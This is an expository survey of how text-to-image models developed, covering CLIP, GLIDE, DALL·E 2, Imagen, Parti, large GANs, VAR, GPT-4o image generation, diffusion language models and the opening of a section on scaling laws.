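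Suppose the caption mentions a red fox in snow, and one region of the image is where the fox's back is forming. If that region's scores are 3 for "fox", 2 for "red" and 1 for "snow", the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the region receives the three words' $V$ vectors mixed in those proportions. A background region would get most of its mixture from "snow". The network learns to match words to regions without labels, from the ordinary noise-removal loss, because knowing the right word helps it predict the noise.

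In tests for Imagen, Saharia and colleagues found that letting each image region attend to the caption's full sequence of vectors gave clearly better pictures and better matches to the caption than averaging the vectors into one or combining them with learned weights.

### CLIP

OpenAI built CLIP for image recognition. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its own caption end up with similar vectors. Each update takes $N$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. The loss for picture $i$ is

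$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

which is small when the picture matches its own caption much better than the other $N-1$. Each caption has a matching term. With $N = 32{,}768$, one update compares more than a billion pairings.

Radford and colleagues had first trained a transformer to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognize ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Training the simpler model to match images with captions instead made it another four times as efficient.

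CLIP's text encoder is small, with 63 million parameters in the base version, because its size had little effect on CLIP's accuracy. Matching images to captions probably also requires little grammar. Recognizing a corgi and a beach is usually enough to pick the right caption out of 32,768, and the network rarely has to determine which of two cubes is red.

### GLIDE

For *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) widened the U-Net that had beaten GANs on ImageNet earlier that year to 2.3 billion parameters. Alongside it, they trained a text encoder with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, on the same captioned images that OpenAI had used for DALL·E. The encoder's summary vector replaces the class label, and its full sequence of vectors joins the U-Net's attention layers, so each image region can attend to other regions and the words in one operation. The model generates 64×64 images,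 and a second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters enlarges them to 256×256.

GLIDE also compared two kinds of guidance for captions. For CLIP guidance, Nichol and colleagues trained a new CLIP on noisy pictures. At each sampling step they computed how similar the noisy picture was to the caption and pushed the picture in the direction that raised the similarity. For classifier-free guidance they trained the finished model a little longer with 20% of the captions blanked out. People then compared pairs of pictures made from COCO captions:

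| Guidance in GLIDE | Match to caption (Elo) | Realism (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. By these scores, raters would find the picture made with classifier-free guidance more realistic than the one made with CLIP guidance in about 71% of pairs, and a better match to the caption in about 62%. Compared with no guidance, CLIP guidance improved the match but hardly changed realism.

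An automatic score computed with CLIP ranked the two methods in the opposite order on caption matching. Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance makes changes that raise CLIP's similarity score without improving the picture, the same concern raised earlier about following a classifier's gradient.

Raters preferred GLIDE's pictures to the original DALL·E's 87% of the time for realism and 69% of the time for caption match, even though CLIP had been used to select the best of many DALL·E pictures for each caption. To check whether this was only because DALL·E's pictures were blurry, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL·E's own lossy compression. Raters still preferred GLIDE's, 66% of the time for realism and 61% for caption match. The two systems took about the same training compute, although DALL·E was larger, at 12 billion parameters. GLIDE failed on some unusual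 requests, such as a cat with eight legs or a car with triangular wheels.

### DALL·E 2

In April 2022, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the task in two. Their system first decides what the picture should contain, in the form of a CLIP image vector, and then draws a picture that has this vector. With $y$ for the caption, $z$ for the image vector and $x$ for the picture,

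$$P(x|y) = P(x|z,y)\,P(z|y)$$

To draw a picture, the system goes through these steps:

1. A network called the prior, with a billion parameters, turns the caption into a CLIP image vector. It is a small diffusion model that removes noise from a vector instead of a picture. It produces two candidates and keeps the one closer to CLIP's vector for the caption.
2. The decoder, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with GLIDE's design, draws a 64×64 picture from that vector. It receives the vector both as a summary and as four extra "words" in its attention layers.
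3. Two more diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256×256 and then to 1,024×1,024. They don't use the caption at all.

The prior improved FID, even though CLIP already gives captions and pictures comparable vectors. FID was 7.99 with the prior, 16.55 when the caption's vector was fed straight into a decoder trained on image vectors, and 9.16 with a decoder trained on caption vectors from the start. People preferred the version with the prior to the decoder trained on caption vectors 57% of the time for realism and 53% for caption match, a small advantage.

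Raters preferred DALL·E 2's pictures to GLIDE's 70.5% of the time for variety, but only 45.3% of the time for caption match. On realism the two tied within the margin of error, with DALL·E 2 preferred 48.9% of the time. DALL·E 2's pictures are more varied because of its image vector. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for one caption converge on the same camera angle, colours and size. In DALL·E 2, the image vector sets the content before the decoder starts, so guiding the decoder improves lighting and texture without making the pictures more alike. The public used a production version of DALL·E 2 that OpenAI had trained longer, on more pictures and with a filter for attractive ones, so these comparisons probably understate the quality of what users saw.

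The image vector also loses information. DALL·E 2 did worse than GLIDE on "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a CLIP vector records which colours and objects are present but doesn't reliably record which colour belongs to which object. They had kept GLIDE's text encoder in the decoder to make up for this, but it helped little. DALL·E 2 was also poor at spelling words in its images, perhaps because the vector doesn't precisely encode the letters in a picture.

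### Imagen

Google took a simpler approach a month later. Imagen passes the caption through T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone, and gives the resulting vectors to an ordinary cascade of diffusion models. T5 had been trained to restore passages deleted from about 800 gigabytes of web text. Saharia and colleagues used only its encoder, the half that turns text into vectors. The encoder has 4.6 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion in Imagen's three image networks combined. They kept the encoder's parameters fixed, so they could compute the vectors for every caption once and store them, and the encoder added almost no computation to training.

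The Imagen paper compared eight text encoders, training a separate 64×64 diffusion model with 300 million parameters for each: five sizes of T5, two sizes of the older language model BERT, and CLIP's text encoder. For each encoder, it plotted FID against a CLIP-based score for caption match at guidance weights from 1 to 10. Larger versions of T5 improved both. In a separate test with the encoder fixed, enlarging the U-Net from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but less.

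Imagen's best-known claim is that enlarging the text encoder helps more than enlarging the image network. The test behind this claim did not compare equal increases in size, since the U-Net grew about sevenfold while T5's largest version has well over a hundred times as many parameters as its smallest. The two increases are roughly comparable in compute, though, because enlarging a frozen encoder adds much less compute than enlarging a U-Net by the same factor.

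One result from the same experiment fits the claim less well: on COCO captions, CLIP's text encoder did as well as T5-XXL, although it is far smaller. T5 did better only on harder captions. Saharia and colleagues trained two larger models, with a billion parameters each, and raters found that the T5 version matched the caption better in all 11 categories of a new set of difficult prompts. Training on pictures apparently makes a small encoder good at naming what is in a scene, while training on a great deal of text helps with complicated sentences.

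They also compared Imagen with real photographs, using 200 randomly chosen COCO captions. Raters said whether each caption accurately described its picture, with "yes" scored as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen averaged 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error. When raters had to choose the more realistic of Imagen's picture and the photograph, shown side by side, they picked Imagen's 39.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. This rose to 43.9% for captions without people, so Imagen did worse on pictures with people.

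The tie on captions is less impressive than it sounds, because the test could barely distinguish good systems from very good ones. COCO captions describe everyday scenes in a few words, and even the real photographs did not score 100.

### DrawBench

Saharia and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, DrawBench, with about 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some categories test one skill, such as colours, counting, positions or written text. Others contain long descriptions, rare words, misspellings ("Rbefraigerator"), conflicting scenes ("A horse riding an astronaut") or prompts that other people had used to expose weaknesses in image generators. For each category, 25 raters compared sets of eight pictures from two systems and chose which set had higher quality and which fitted the prompt better, or said they had no preference.

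| Imagen against | Categories where raters preferred Imagen's match to the prompt | Categories where they preferred its quality |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| GLIDE | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Some of Imagen's largest leads over DALL·E 2 were in rendering colours, positions and written text, which depend on information that a single CLIP vector loses. GLIDE, an older system, also handled colours better than DALL·E 2. Raters also preferred Imagen to latent diffusion overall.

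The same team designed DrawBench and the winning model, and each category averages fewer than 20 prompts, so the exact margins mean little. The systems differed in training data and size as well as in text encoder. The comparison of T5 and CLIP is better evidence about encoders, because Saharia and colleagues trained both image models for that purpose.

### Captions from the web

All of these systems learned from captions written for other purposes. Many web pages attach a short description, called alt text, to each picture for screen readers and search engines. Hand-captioned sets such as COCO hold a few million captions at most, while the web has billions of alt-text descriptions.

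OpenAI published CLIP but kept its 400 million training pairs private, and other companies did the same with theirs. LAION, whose list supplied Stable Diffusion's training pictures, used CLIP to build a public substitute. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the process:

1. Search the pages of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pictures with alt text.
2. Download the pictures and drop those with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data.
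3. Compute the CLIP similarity of each picture and its text, and drop English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

The CLIP filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion pictures. Of the 5.85 billion pairs that remained, 2.32 billion had English text, more than 20 times as many as in any other public set of English captions. To check the data's quality, Schuhmann and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on 400 million of the pairs, and these matched or came close to OpenAI's. Imagen trained on LAION's earlier set of 400 million pairs and about 460 million of Google's own.

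More training data did not always help. Ramesh and colleagues trained DALL·E 2's CLIP model on about 650 million images, but they trained its prior, decoder and upsamplers on only about 250 million of them because adding the noisier remainder made the generated images worse.

Uncurated web data also contains harmful material. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only. Google cited an outside audit that had found pornography and racist slurs in the smaller LAION set as one reason for not releasing Imagen. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

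### Captions written by machine

Alt text often describes its image poorly. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al., 2023), the paper on DALL·E 3, shows a photograph of a white bathtub whose alt text advertises a plumbing shop. Even accurate captions tend to leave out the number, position and colour of objects and the text on signs, and a model can't learn these details from captions that omit them.

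Betker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to caption a picture from its CLIP vector. They then trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered background, colours, style and any visible text, and used it to write new captions for their whole collection. The new caption for the bathtub is 75 words long. With punctuation, it exceeds the 76 tokens that CLIP's original text encoder accepts, but their image generator used T5-XXL.

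They trained otherwise identical diffusion models on the same pictures with different captions. The models trained on 95% machine-written captions scored slightly higher on caption match (again computed with CLIP) when the test used the original captions, and much higher when it used the detailed ones. Mixes with more machine-written captions did better throughout. The remaining 5% were written by people, to keep the model from depending on quirks of the machine-written captions, such as always beginning with "a".

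A model trained on long descriptions expects long descriptions, and users type short ones. DALL·E 3 solves this by having GPT-4 expand the request before drawing. On DrawBench, with a version of GPT-4 that can see pictures as the judge, the results were:

| Pictures judged correct on DrawBench | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 49.0% | 46.9% | 70.4% |
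| Prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 52.4% | 51.1% | 81.0% |

Expansion gave the two older systems three or four points and DALL·E 3 more than ten. The automatic judge was no better than chance at some tasks, including counting, so Betker and colleagues also asked people. The ratings imply that people would pick DALL·E 3 over DALL·E 2 in about 69% of pairs. Better captions were only one of many improvements in DALL·E 3, and Betker and colleagues warn that they did not test the others separately, so only the experiment with identical models isolates the effect of rewriting captions.

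The image model also learns the captioner's mistakes. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stand, and so was DALL·E 3 when given prompts containing "to the left of" or "behind". The captioner also made up species names for plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 drew specific species poorly.

The method spread anyway. Chickering and colleagues, for example, re-captioned their web images with several vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) and trained on a mix of long, medium, short and original captions.

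### Borrowed progress

Image generation advanced quickly in 2022 partly because researchers reused transformers that others had trained earlier for other purposes. Google published T5 in 2019 for tasks such as translation and summarizing. Saharia and colleagues used it as the text encoder for Imagen, a diffusion model, which gave image generation the benefit of several years of progress in language modelling without anyone training a new language model. CLIP was even more useful. It guided GLIDE's test pictures, supplied DALL·E 2's image vectors, filtered LAION's collection and scored nearly everyone's results, and in 2023 it encoded images for OpenAI's captioner. The 2021 latent diffusion model had a text encoder trained along with its U-Net, but Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, frozen, and its model card credits Imagen for the idea.

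Reusing pretrained text encoders makes the image models of 2022 seem to have needed less compute than they did. A count of Imagen's training compute leaves out the compute Google had used to train T5. Chickering and colleagues later followed the same convention, excluding the frozen encoder from their counts of compute and parameters.

This explanation does not fully account for GLIDE. Its text encoder was trained only on image captions, yet GLIDE beat DALL·E by a wide margin on realism with the same training compute. The gain in realism came from diffusion and guidance. Encoders borrowed from other models mattered most for following complicated prompts, where Imagen outperformed its rivals on DrawBench.

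Using an existing language model as the text encoder brings quick gains because the model is already trained. The same model can't provide that gain twice, so further gains of this kind depend on better language models, which kept appearing.

### Text encoders in 2025 and 2026

Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX models still used CLIP, T5 or both. Developers have since moved to general-purpose language models, often ones that also accept images. Alibaba's Qwen-Image (August 2025) uses the company's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 (November 2025) uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral. Chickering and colleagues use Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, and keep its weights frozen, as Google did with T5.

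These models take a conversation as input, so Qwen-Image wraps the user's prompt in a chat message that asks for a detailed description of the picture. According to *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Qwen-Image discards the vectors for the opening instructions but keeps those for the markers that close the message. The image network therefore receives a few vectors that correspond to no word in the prompt, which did not happen with CLIP or T5.

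Stronger language models still seem to make better text encoders. *Lens* (2026) compared four encoders in a small test model and chose GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Stronger encoders made the pictures follow prompts better and shortened training. They also let a model trained only on English captions accept prompts in other languages, because the encoder could already process those languages.

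Newer text encoders are not always better. *i1* (2026) found that Google's T5Gemma models, which keep T5's division into a reading half and a writing half, worked better as text encoders than Qwen3-VL with 2 or 4 billion parameters. Adding instructions, as Qwen-Image does, raised the smaller Qwen model's score on one prompt-following test only from 82.29 to 82.82. T5Gemma may work better because its reading half lets each word's vector draw on the words after it as well as those before it, while a model built to write text uses only the words before it.

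OpenAI and Google publish little about how their current image systems process a prompt, but OpenAI has described image generation in GPT-4o as part of the language model. That design needs no separate text encoder, because the same model reads the prompt and generates the image.

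## Rival generators at similar scale: token-predicting transformers and large GANs

Diffusion, guidance, pretrained text encoders and datasets of hundreds of millions of captioned images all came into use in image generation at about the same time, so any of them could have driven the advance. To find out whether diffusion itself was needed, we have to look at systems that had similar data and budgets but generated images another way.

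### DALL·E

OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021, eleven months before GLIDE. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a language model that continues a caption with a picture. Predicting pixels directly would not have worked well. A 256×256 picture has 196,608 colour values, which would take far too much memory, and the network would spend most of its capacity on how neighbouring pixels relate instead of on recognizable shapes. So they worked in two stages:

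1. Train a discrete autoencoder. Its encoder turns a 256×256 picture into a 32×32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a list of 8,192, and its decoder rebuilds the picture. The grid takes about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 197 for the pixels.
2. Split the caption into at most 256 text tokens, put the picture's 1,024 tokens after them, and train a 12-billion-parameter transformer to predict each token from the ones before it.

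DALL·E's transformer generated 1,024 image tokens from a caption, one at a time, and the decoder converted them into pixels. The model produced 512 images per caption, and CLIP selected the one that matched best.

The loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the transformer gave to the correct token. Guessing blindly among 8,192 tokens gives a loss of 9.0, and a probability of 2% gives 3.9. The target is fixed, as it is in diffusion, so DALL·E also avoided the instability of GANs. However, training used 16-bit numbers, and above a billion parameters some of the corrections became so small that they rounded to zero and training diverged. Ramesh and colleagues called this the most challenging part of the project and solved it by scaling the corrections separately in each block of the network.

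DALL·E trained on 250 million captioned pictures. Raters found its pictures more realistic than those of DF-GAN, a GAN trained on COCO itself, for 90% of captions, and a better match to the caption for 93%. But its COCO FID was up to two points worse than the best earlier system's, largely because its autoencoder loses fur, thin lines and small writing. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures, DALL·E had the best FID by about six points. It trailed by nearly 40 FID points on a specialized collection of bird photographs.

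In the first direct comparison, raters preferred pictures from GLIDE, a diffusion model, to DALL·E's at about the same training compute. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI then built both a token-predicting prior and a diffusion prior, and the diffusion prior used less compute and gave better pictures. This is good evidence for diffusion, since OpenAI had also made DALL·E and knew how to train token-predicting models.

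Still, DALL·E was a weak representative of its family by late 2021. It had a crude autoencoder and, unlike GLIDE, no guidance.

### Parti

Google published Parti in June 2022, a month after Imagen (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*). Parti kept DALL·E's plan and its 32×32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, but improved nearly every part. Its transformer-based autoencoder rebuilt pictures more faithfully than DALL·E's. After training the autoencoder, the researchers froze its encoder and trained a much larger decoder, with about 600 million parameters, to sharpen the output. A small convolutional network then enlarged the pictures to 1,024×1,024.

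These transformers also used classifier-free guidance, which does not depend on diffusion. At each position, the transformer scores every possible token with and without the caption, and the sampler amplifies the difference with the same formula as diffusion models. If the caption raises a token's score by 0.5, that token becomes 1.6 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores did not change. With a guidance weight of 3, it becomes 4.5 times as likely. Guidance improved the match between image and caption so much that Parti needed only 16 candidates per caption instead of 512.

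Yu and colleagues trained four sizes on the same data. FID on COCO was 14.10 at 350 million parameters, 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. The last step improved FID by less than a point but changed the pictures more than that suggests:

- **Writing.** The 3-billion model garbled signs, and the 20-billion model correctly wrote "Very Deep Learning" on one.
- **Knowledge.** Asked for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion model drew a clean sports car that never existed, apparently a blend of several from the 1960s. Only the largest model drew the right car.
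- **Counting.** The largest model managed four cats around a dog.

Raters compared images from the 20-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models on 1,600 varied prompts. They preferred the larger model's images for matching the prompt in 62.7% of comparisons and for realism in 56.8%. The two models did equally well on fruit, vegetables and plants.

Imagen's better spelling came partly from T5, a large pretrained language model, but Parti learned to spell without one. Pretraining Parti's text encoder helped only marginally at 3 billion parameters, so most of the improvement probably came from the model's size.

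Parti's FID of 7.23 and Imagen's 7.27 are effectively equal, though Parti had the slight advantage of choosing among 16 pictures. Parti also used at least four times as much training compute, and probably more. It trained on 3.7 billion pictures of 1,024 tokens each, which comes to about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at the usual six operations per parameter per token. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put Imagen's training at about 4,755 days on one Google TPU v4 chip, which is at most $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, assuming full speed throughout. Parti's 3-billion-parameter version, trained with about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, already had a better FID than DALL·E 2.

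### GANs with web-scale data

When diffusion models took over image generation, nobody had trained a GAN on comparable data, so in 2022 it was unclear whether GANs had reached a limit or had just fallen out of favour. Two groups tested this in early 2023.

Kang and colleagues, at Adobe, the South Korean university POSTECH and Carnegie Mellon University, first tried the obvious thing. They added captions to StyleGAN2 and made it 5.7 times larger. FID got worse, rising from 29.91 to 34.07, and the match to captions barely moved. Their system, GigaGAN, needed a series of repairs before size helped:

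- Ordinary attention layers often made training collapse. They replaced the usual relevance score with one based on the distance between vectors, which limits how sharply the output can change.
- One fixed set of filters could not serve every kind of picture, so the generator mixes its filters from a bank according to the caption.
- The generator's low-resolution layers had become inactive, so the discriminator now judges the picture at several sizes.
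- The discriminator tended to ignore captions. They showed it real pictures with the wrong captions and trained it to reject them.
- CLIP supplied two further losses.

These changes lowered FID to 13.67 at 164 million parameters. Enlarging the network to 650 million parameters and training it for much longer lowered FID to 9.18. The full GigaGAN, including its upsampler, has a billion parameters.

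Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) trained *StyleGAN-T* on a tighter budget of four weeks on 64 A100 chips, about a quarter of Stable Diffusion's compute. Making the generator deeper at first caused mode collapse early in training. They solved this by having half the layers contribute almost nothing at the start and letting their contribution grow during training. After that they saw no instability, even at a billion parameters.

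| System | Method | Parameters | COCO FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | Tokens | 12 billion | 27.50 | – |
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 5.5 billion | 10.39 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 9.62 | 2.9 |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 3 billion | 7.27 | 9.1 |
| Parti, second largest | Tokens | 3 billion | 8.10 | 6.4 |
| Parti, largest | Tokens | 20 billion | 7.23 | – |
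| GigaGAN | GAN | 1 billion | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| StyleGAN-T | GAN | 1 billion | 13.90 | 0.10 |

(The StyleGAN-T row comes from Sauer and colleagues and the others from Kang and colleagues. The systems differ in training data and text encoders, and Imagen and Parti ran on faster chips.)

GigaGAN generated a 512×512 image about 22 times as fast as Stable Diffusion, with a slightly better FID and less training (4,783 A100 days against 6,250). But Kang and colleagues acknowledged that its images were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and matched the prompt less well, even though GigaGAN had the better FID. FID is a poor guide for differences this small. Yang and colleagues lowered one StyleGAN model's FID from 2.81 to 2.65 just by choosing which of its images to count.

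At 64×64, StyleGAN-T had an FID of 7.30, slightly better than GLIDE's 7.40. At 256×256 it fell well behind, probably because only about a ninth of its compute went to sizes above 64×64. Like DALL·E 2, which also relied on CLIP, it gave attributes to the wrong objects and garbled text.

GANs did best at enlarging pictures. GigaGAN's upsampler enlarged images from 128×128 to 1,024×1,024 in 0.13 seconds with an FID of 1.54, while Stable Diffusion's upscaler took 7.75 seconds and had an FID of 9.39. Stable Diffusion and Parti still used GAN training for their autoencoders, with a discriminator to keep the output sharp.

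### GANs since 2025

One explanation for the lag is that GAN designers kept a network close to one from 2015 because they feared that any change would upset training, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. Huang and colleagues looked for a more stable loss so that they could replace the network.

An ordinary discriminator judges each picture alone, so the generator's pictures can all crowd together just past the boundary between real and generated ones. Huang and colleagues used an older idea, the relativistic loss, which compares a generated picture with a real one:

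$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a realism score that can take any value, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference into a probability. Because real pictures from across the data serve as reference points, the generator does better by covering all of them. The loss also needs two penalties that keep the discriminator's score from changing steeply, one around real pictures and one around generated ones.

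The test used composite images of handwritten digits, with exactly 1,000 kinds of picture. With both penalties, a GAN trained with the classic loss produced 693 of the kinds, and one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. With only the penalty on real pictures, which the StyleGAN series used, training diverged under either loss.

The resulting model, R3GAN, used a modern convolutional network and had an FID of 2.09 on ImageNet at 64×64 in one step, compared with 2.23 in 79 steps for EDM, a strong diffusion model. R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models and well above BigGAN-deep's 0.48. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from captions, so their results don't show whether a GAN can match the best text-to-image systems.

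GANs later adopted transformers as well. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256×256 after only 60 passes through the data, compared with 3.43 for an earlier one-step baseline. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than their rivals, and improves them by making the generator's images at different sizes consistent with one another.

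By then GANs had lost their main advantage, speed, because other models could also generate an image in one step. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026), from October, reports better FIDs than *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* at all three sizes it compares. Its model also beats some multi-step diffusion models.

### Predicting a picture scale by scale

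Token-predicting models had an awkward feature that language does not share. Words come in order, but nothing about a picture says that its top left corner should come first. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced VAR, which predicts whole pictures in increasing detail:

1. An autoencoder turns a picture into a series of token grids, from a single token up to 16×16.
2. The transformer predicts one entire grid at a time, given all the smaller ones.
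3. A decoder turns the grids into pixels.

For a 256×256 picture, this takes ten passes instead of 256. VAR's best FID on ImageNet was 1.73, ahead of the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 at 2.27, and its designers called this the first time a GPT-style model had beaten strong diffusion models at generating images. VAR generates large shapes before details, as diffusion does, which may partly explain its success.

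The ten grids hold 680 tokens in total, compared with 256 in the last one alone. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) notes that the extra tokens lengthen the sequence the network must process, and that keeping every intermediate grid uses more graphics memory.

MAR, also from 2024, combines the two methods. A transformer determines what each part of the picture should contain, and a small diffusion network then draws that part. This removes the fixed list of tokens, and so avoids the rounding that made DALL·E lose fine detail. MAR's largest version has an FID of 1.55 but needs 256 steps of two passes each.

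Larger systems split the work at the level of the whole picture. In GLM-Image, which the Chinese company Z.ai described in January 2026, a 9-billion-parameter transformer produces tokens that lay out the content, and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model renders them in detail. DALL·E 2 split the work similarly, but its first stage was also a diffusion model.

### Image generation in GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation inside GPT-4o, its main model at the time. In an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI (2025) contrasted DALL·E, "which operates as a diffusion model", with the new image generator, "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". OpenAI, which had done the most to establish diffusion in 2021, had returned at least partly to the autoregressive, or token-predicting, approach of the first DALL·E.

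OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that the model trained on images and text together, and that it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with 5 to 8. It was slower, though, and could take up to a minute per picture. According to The Verge, Gabriel Goh, who led the work, speculated that predicting the picture in sequence might explain why the model was better at writing text and at giving each object the right attributes.

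That may be right, but GPT-4o differed from its predecessors in more than one way. It drew on what a large language model had learned, and OpenAI also credits "aggressive post-training". Alibaba's Qwen-Image, a diffusion model with a strong text encoder released a few months later, also rendered long passages of text well. The strength of the language model may matter more than the method used to generate the image.

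Many people suspect that GPT-4o generates images with a hybrid of a transformer and a diffusion model. A sample picture in OpenAI's announcement shows a whiteboard with a sequence from tokens to a transformer, a diffusion model and then pixels, but that text came from the picture's prompt, so it is weak evidence. The newsletter Interconnects gives the same design as its best guess, in which a diffusion model refines a draft made by predicting tokens. OpenAI has not confirmed this design. Its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from 2026, describes filters on requests, uploaded pictures and finished images, but these would work with any kind of generator, so they are not evidence for or against a hybrid.

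### Diffusion for text

While image models were borrowing from language models, some researchers applied diffusion to text. Adding Gaussian noise to words makes little sense, so most diffusion language models hide words instead. In training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all, and a transformer predicts the missing ones. To generate text, the model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks.

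An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 100. The speed-up is usually less than tenfold, because an ordinary model can store its work on earlier tokens, while a diffusion model has to reprocess many positions at every pass.

- LLaDA (February 2025), from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, has 8 billion parameters and did about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. It beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem, a task that suits a model with no fixed direction. As first released, it was slower than ordinary models.
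- Mercury (February 2025) comes from Inception, a start-up co-founded by Stefano Ermon, one of DDIM's designers. Inception reported 1,109 tokens per second for its smallest coding model on Nvidia's H100 chips, and up to ten times the speed of comparable models.
- Gemini Diffusion (May 2025), an experimental model from Google, wrote 1,479 tokens per second. It slightly beat the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 30.9% to 28.5%, but lost clearly on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 40.4% to 56.5%.

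LLaDA 2.0 grew to 100 billion parameters at the end of 2025, and Mercury 2, from February 2026, adds step-by-step reasoning at about 1,000 tokens per second. Diffusion works for language and can be very fast, but it has not displaced token prediction in language modeling as it displaced GANs in image generation. Text has a natural order and little imperceptible detail, so diffusion has fewer advantages for language.

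### Decisive idea or cheapest route

There is a good case that diffusion was the decisive idea. In OpenAI's two comparisons, it beat token prediction with similar or less compute. The large GANs came later, in 2023, and needed many special changes, several of them taken from the systems they were meant to match. GigaGAN used CLIP, LAION's images and attention to individual words, and StyleGAN-T added a CLIP loss to imitate guidance. Without the diffusion models of 2022, it is not obvious that anyone would have known which changes to try, or paid for them.

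Alternatively, diffusion may have been the cheapest of several routes that were all opening as data and compute grew. Parti is the best evidence for this. Google developed it alongside Imagen, so a system with Imagen's FID could have existed by June 2022 even without diffusion. Guidance also worked for token prediction. The rivals may also have progressed slowly more because most researchers moved to diffusion after 2021 than because the methods were near their limits. R3GAN and VAR suggest that GANs and token prediction still had plenty of room to improve.

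The cost of the hardware needed to run a model mattered a great deal in 2022. Parti's largest model would take about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far beyond a home computer, while Stable Diffusion ran in 6.9 gigabytes. GigaGAN, with a billion parameters, would also have fitted, but it came out seven months after Stable Diffusion and produced worse images than DALL·E 2. Without diffusion, a few large companies would probably have had good image generators at about the same time, but everyone else would have waited perhaps a year longer.

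## Scaling: compute, model size and data in diffusion and language models

Parti took at least four times as much training compute as Imagen to reach the same FID, but within the Parti family every larger model produced better images. Compute and method both affect image quality, and researchers use scaling laws to separate their effects.

### The Chinchilla rule

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. A common form for language models is

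$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that no model could remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, so at a fixed compute budget $C$, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

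*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (DeepMind, 2022) examines how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data. The researchers trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters needs twice the tokens and four times the compute. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

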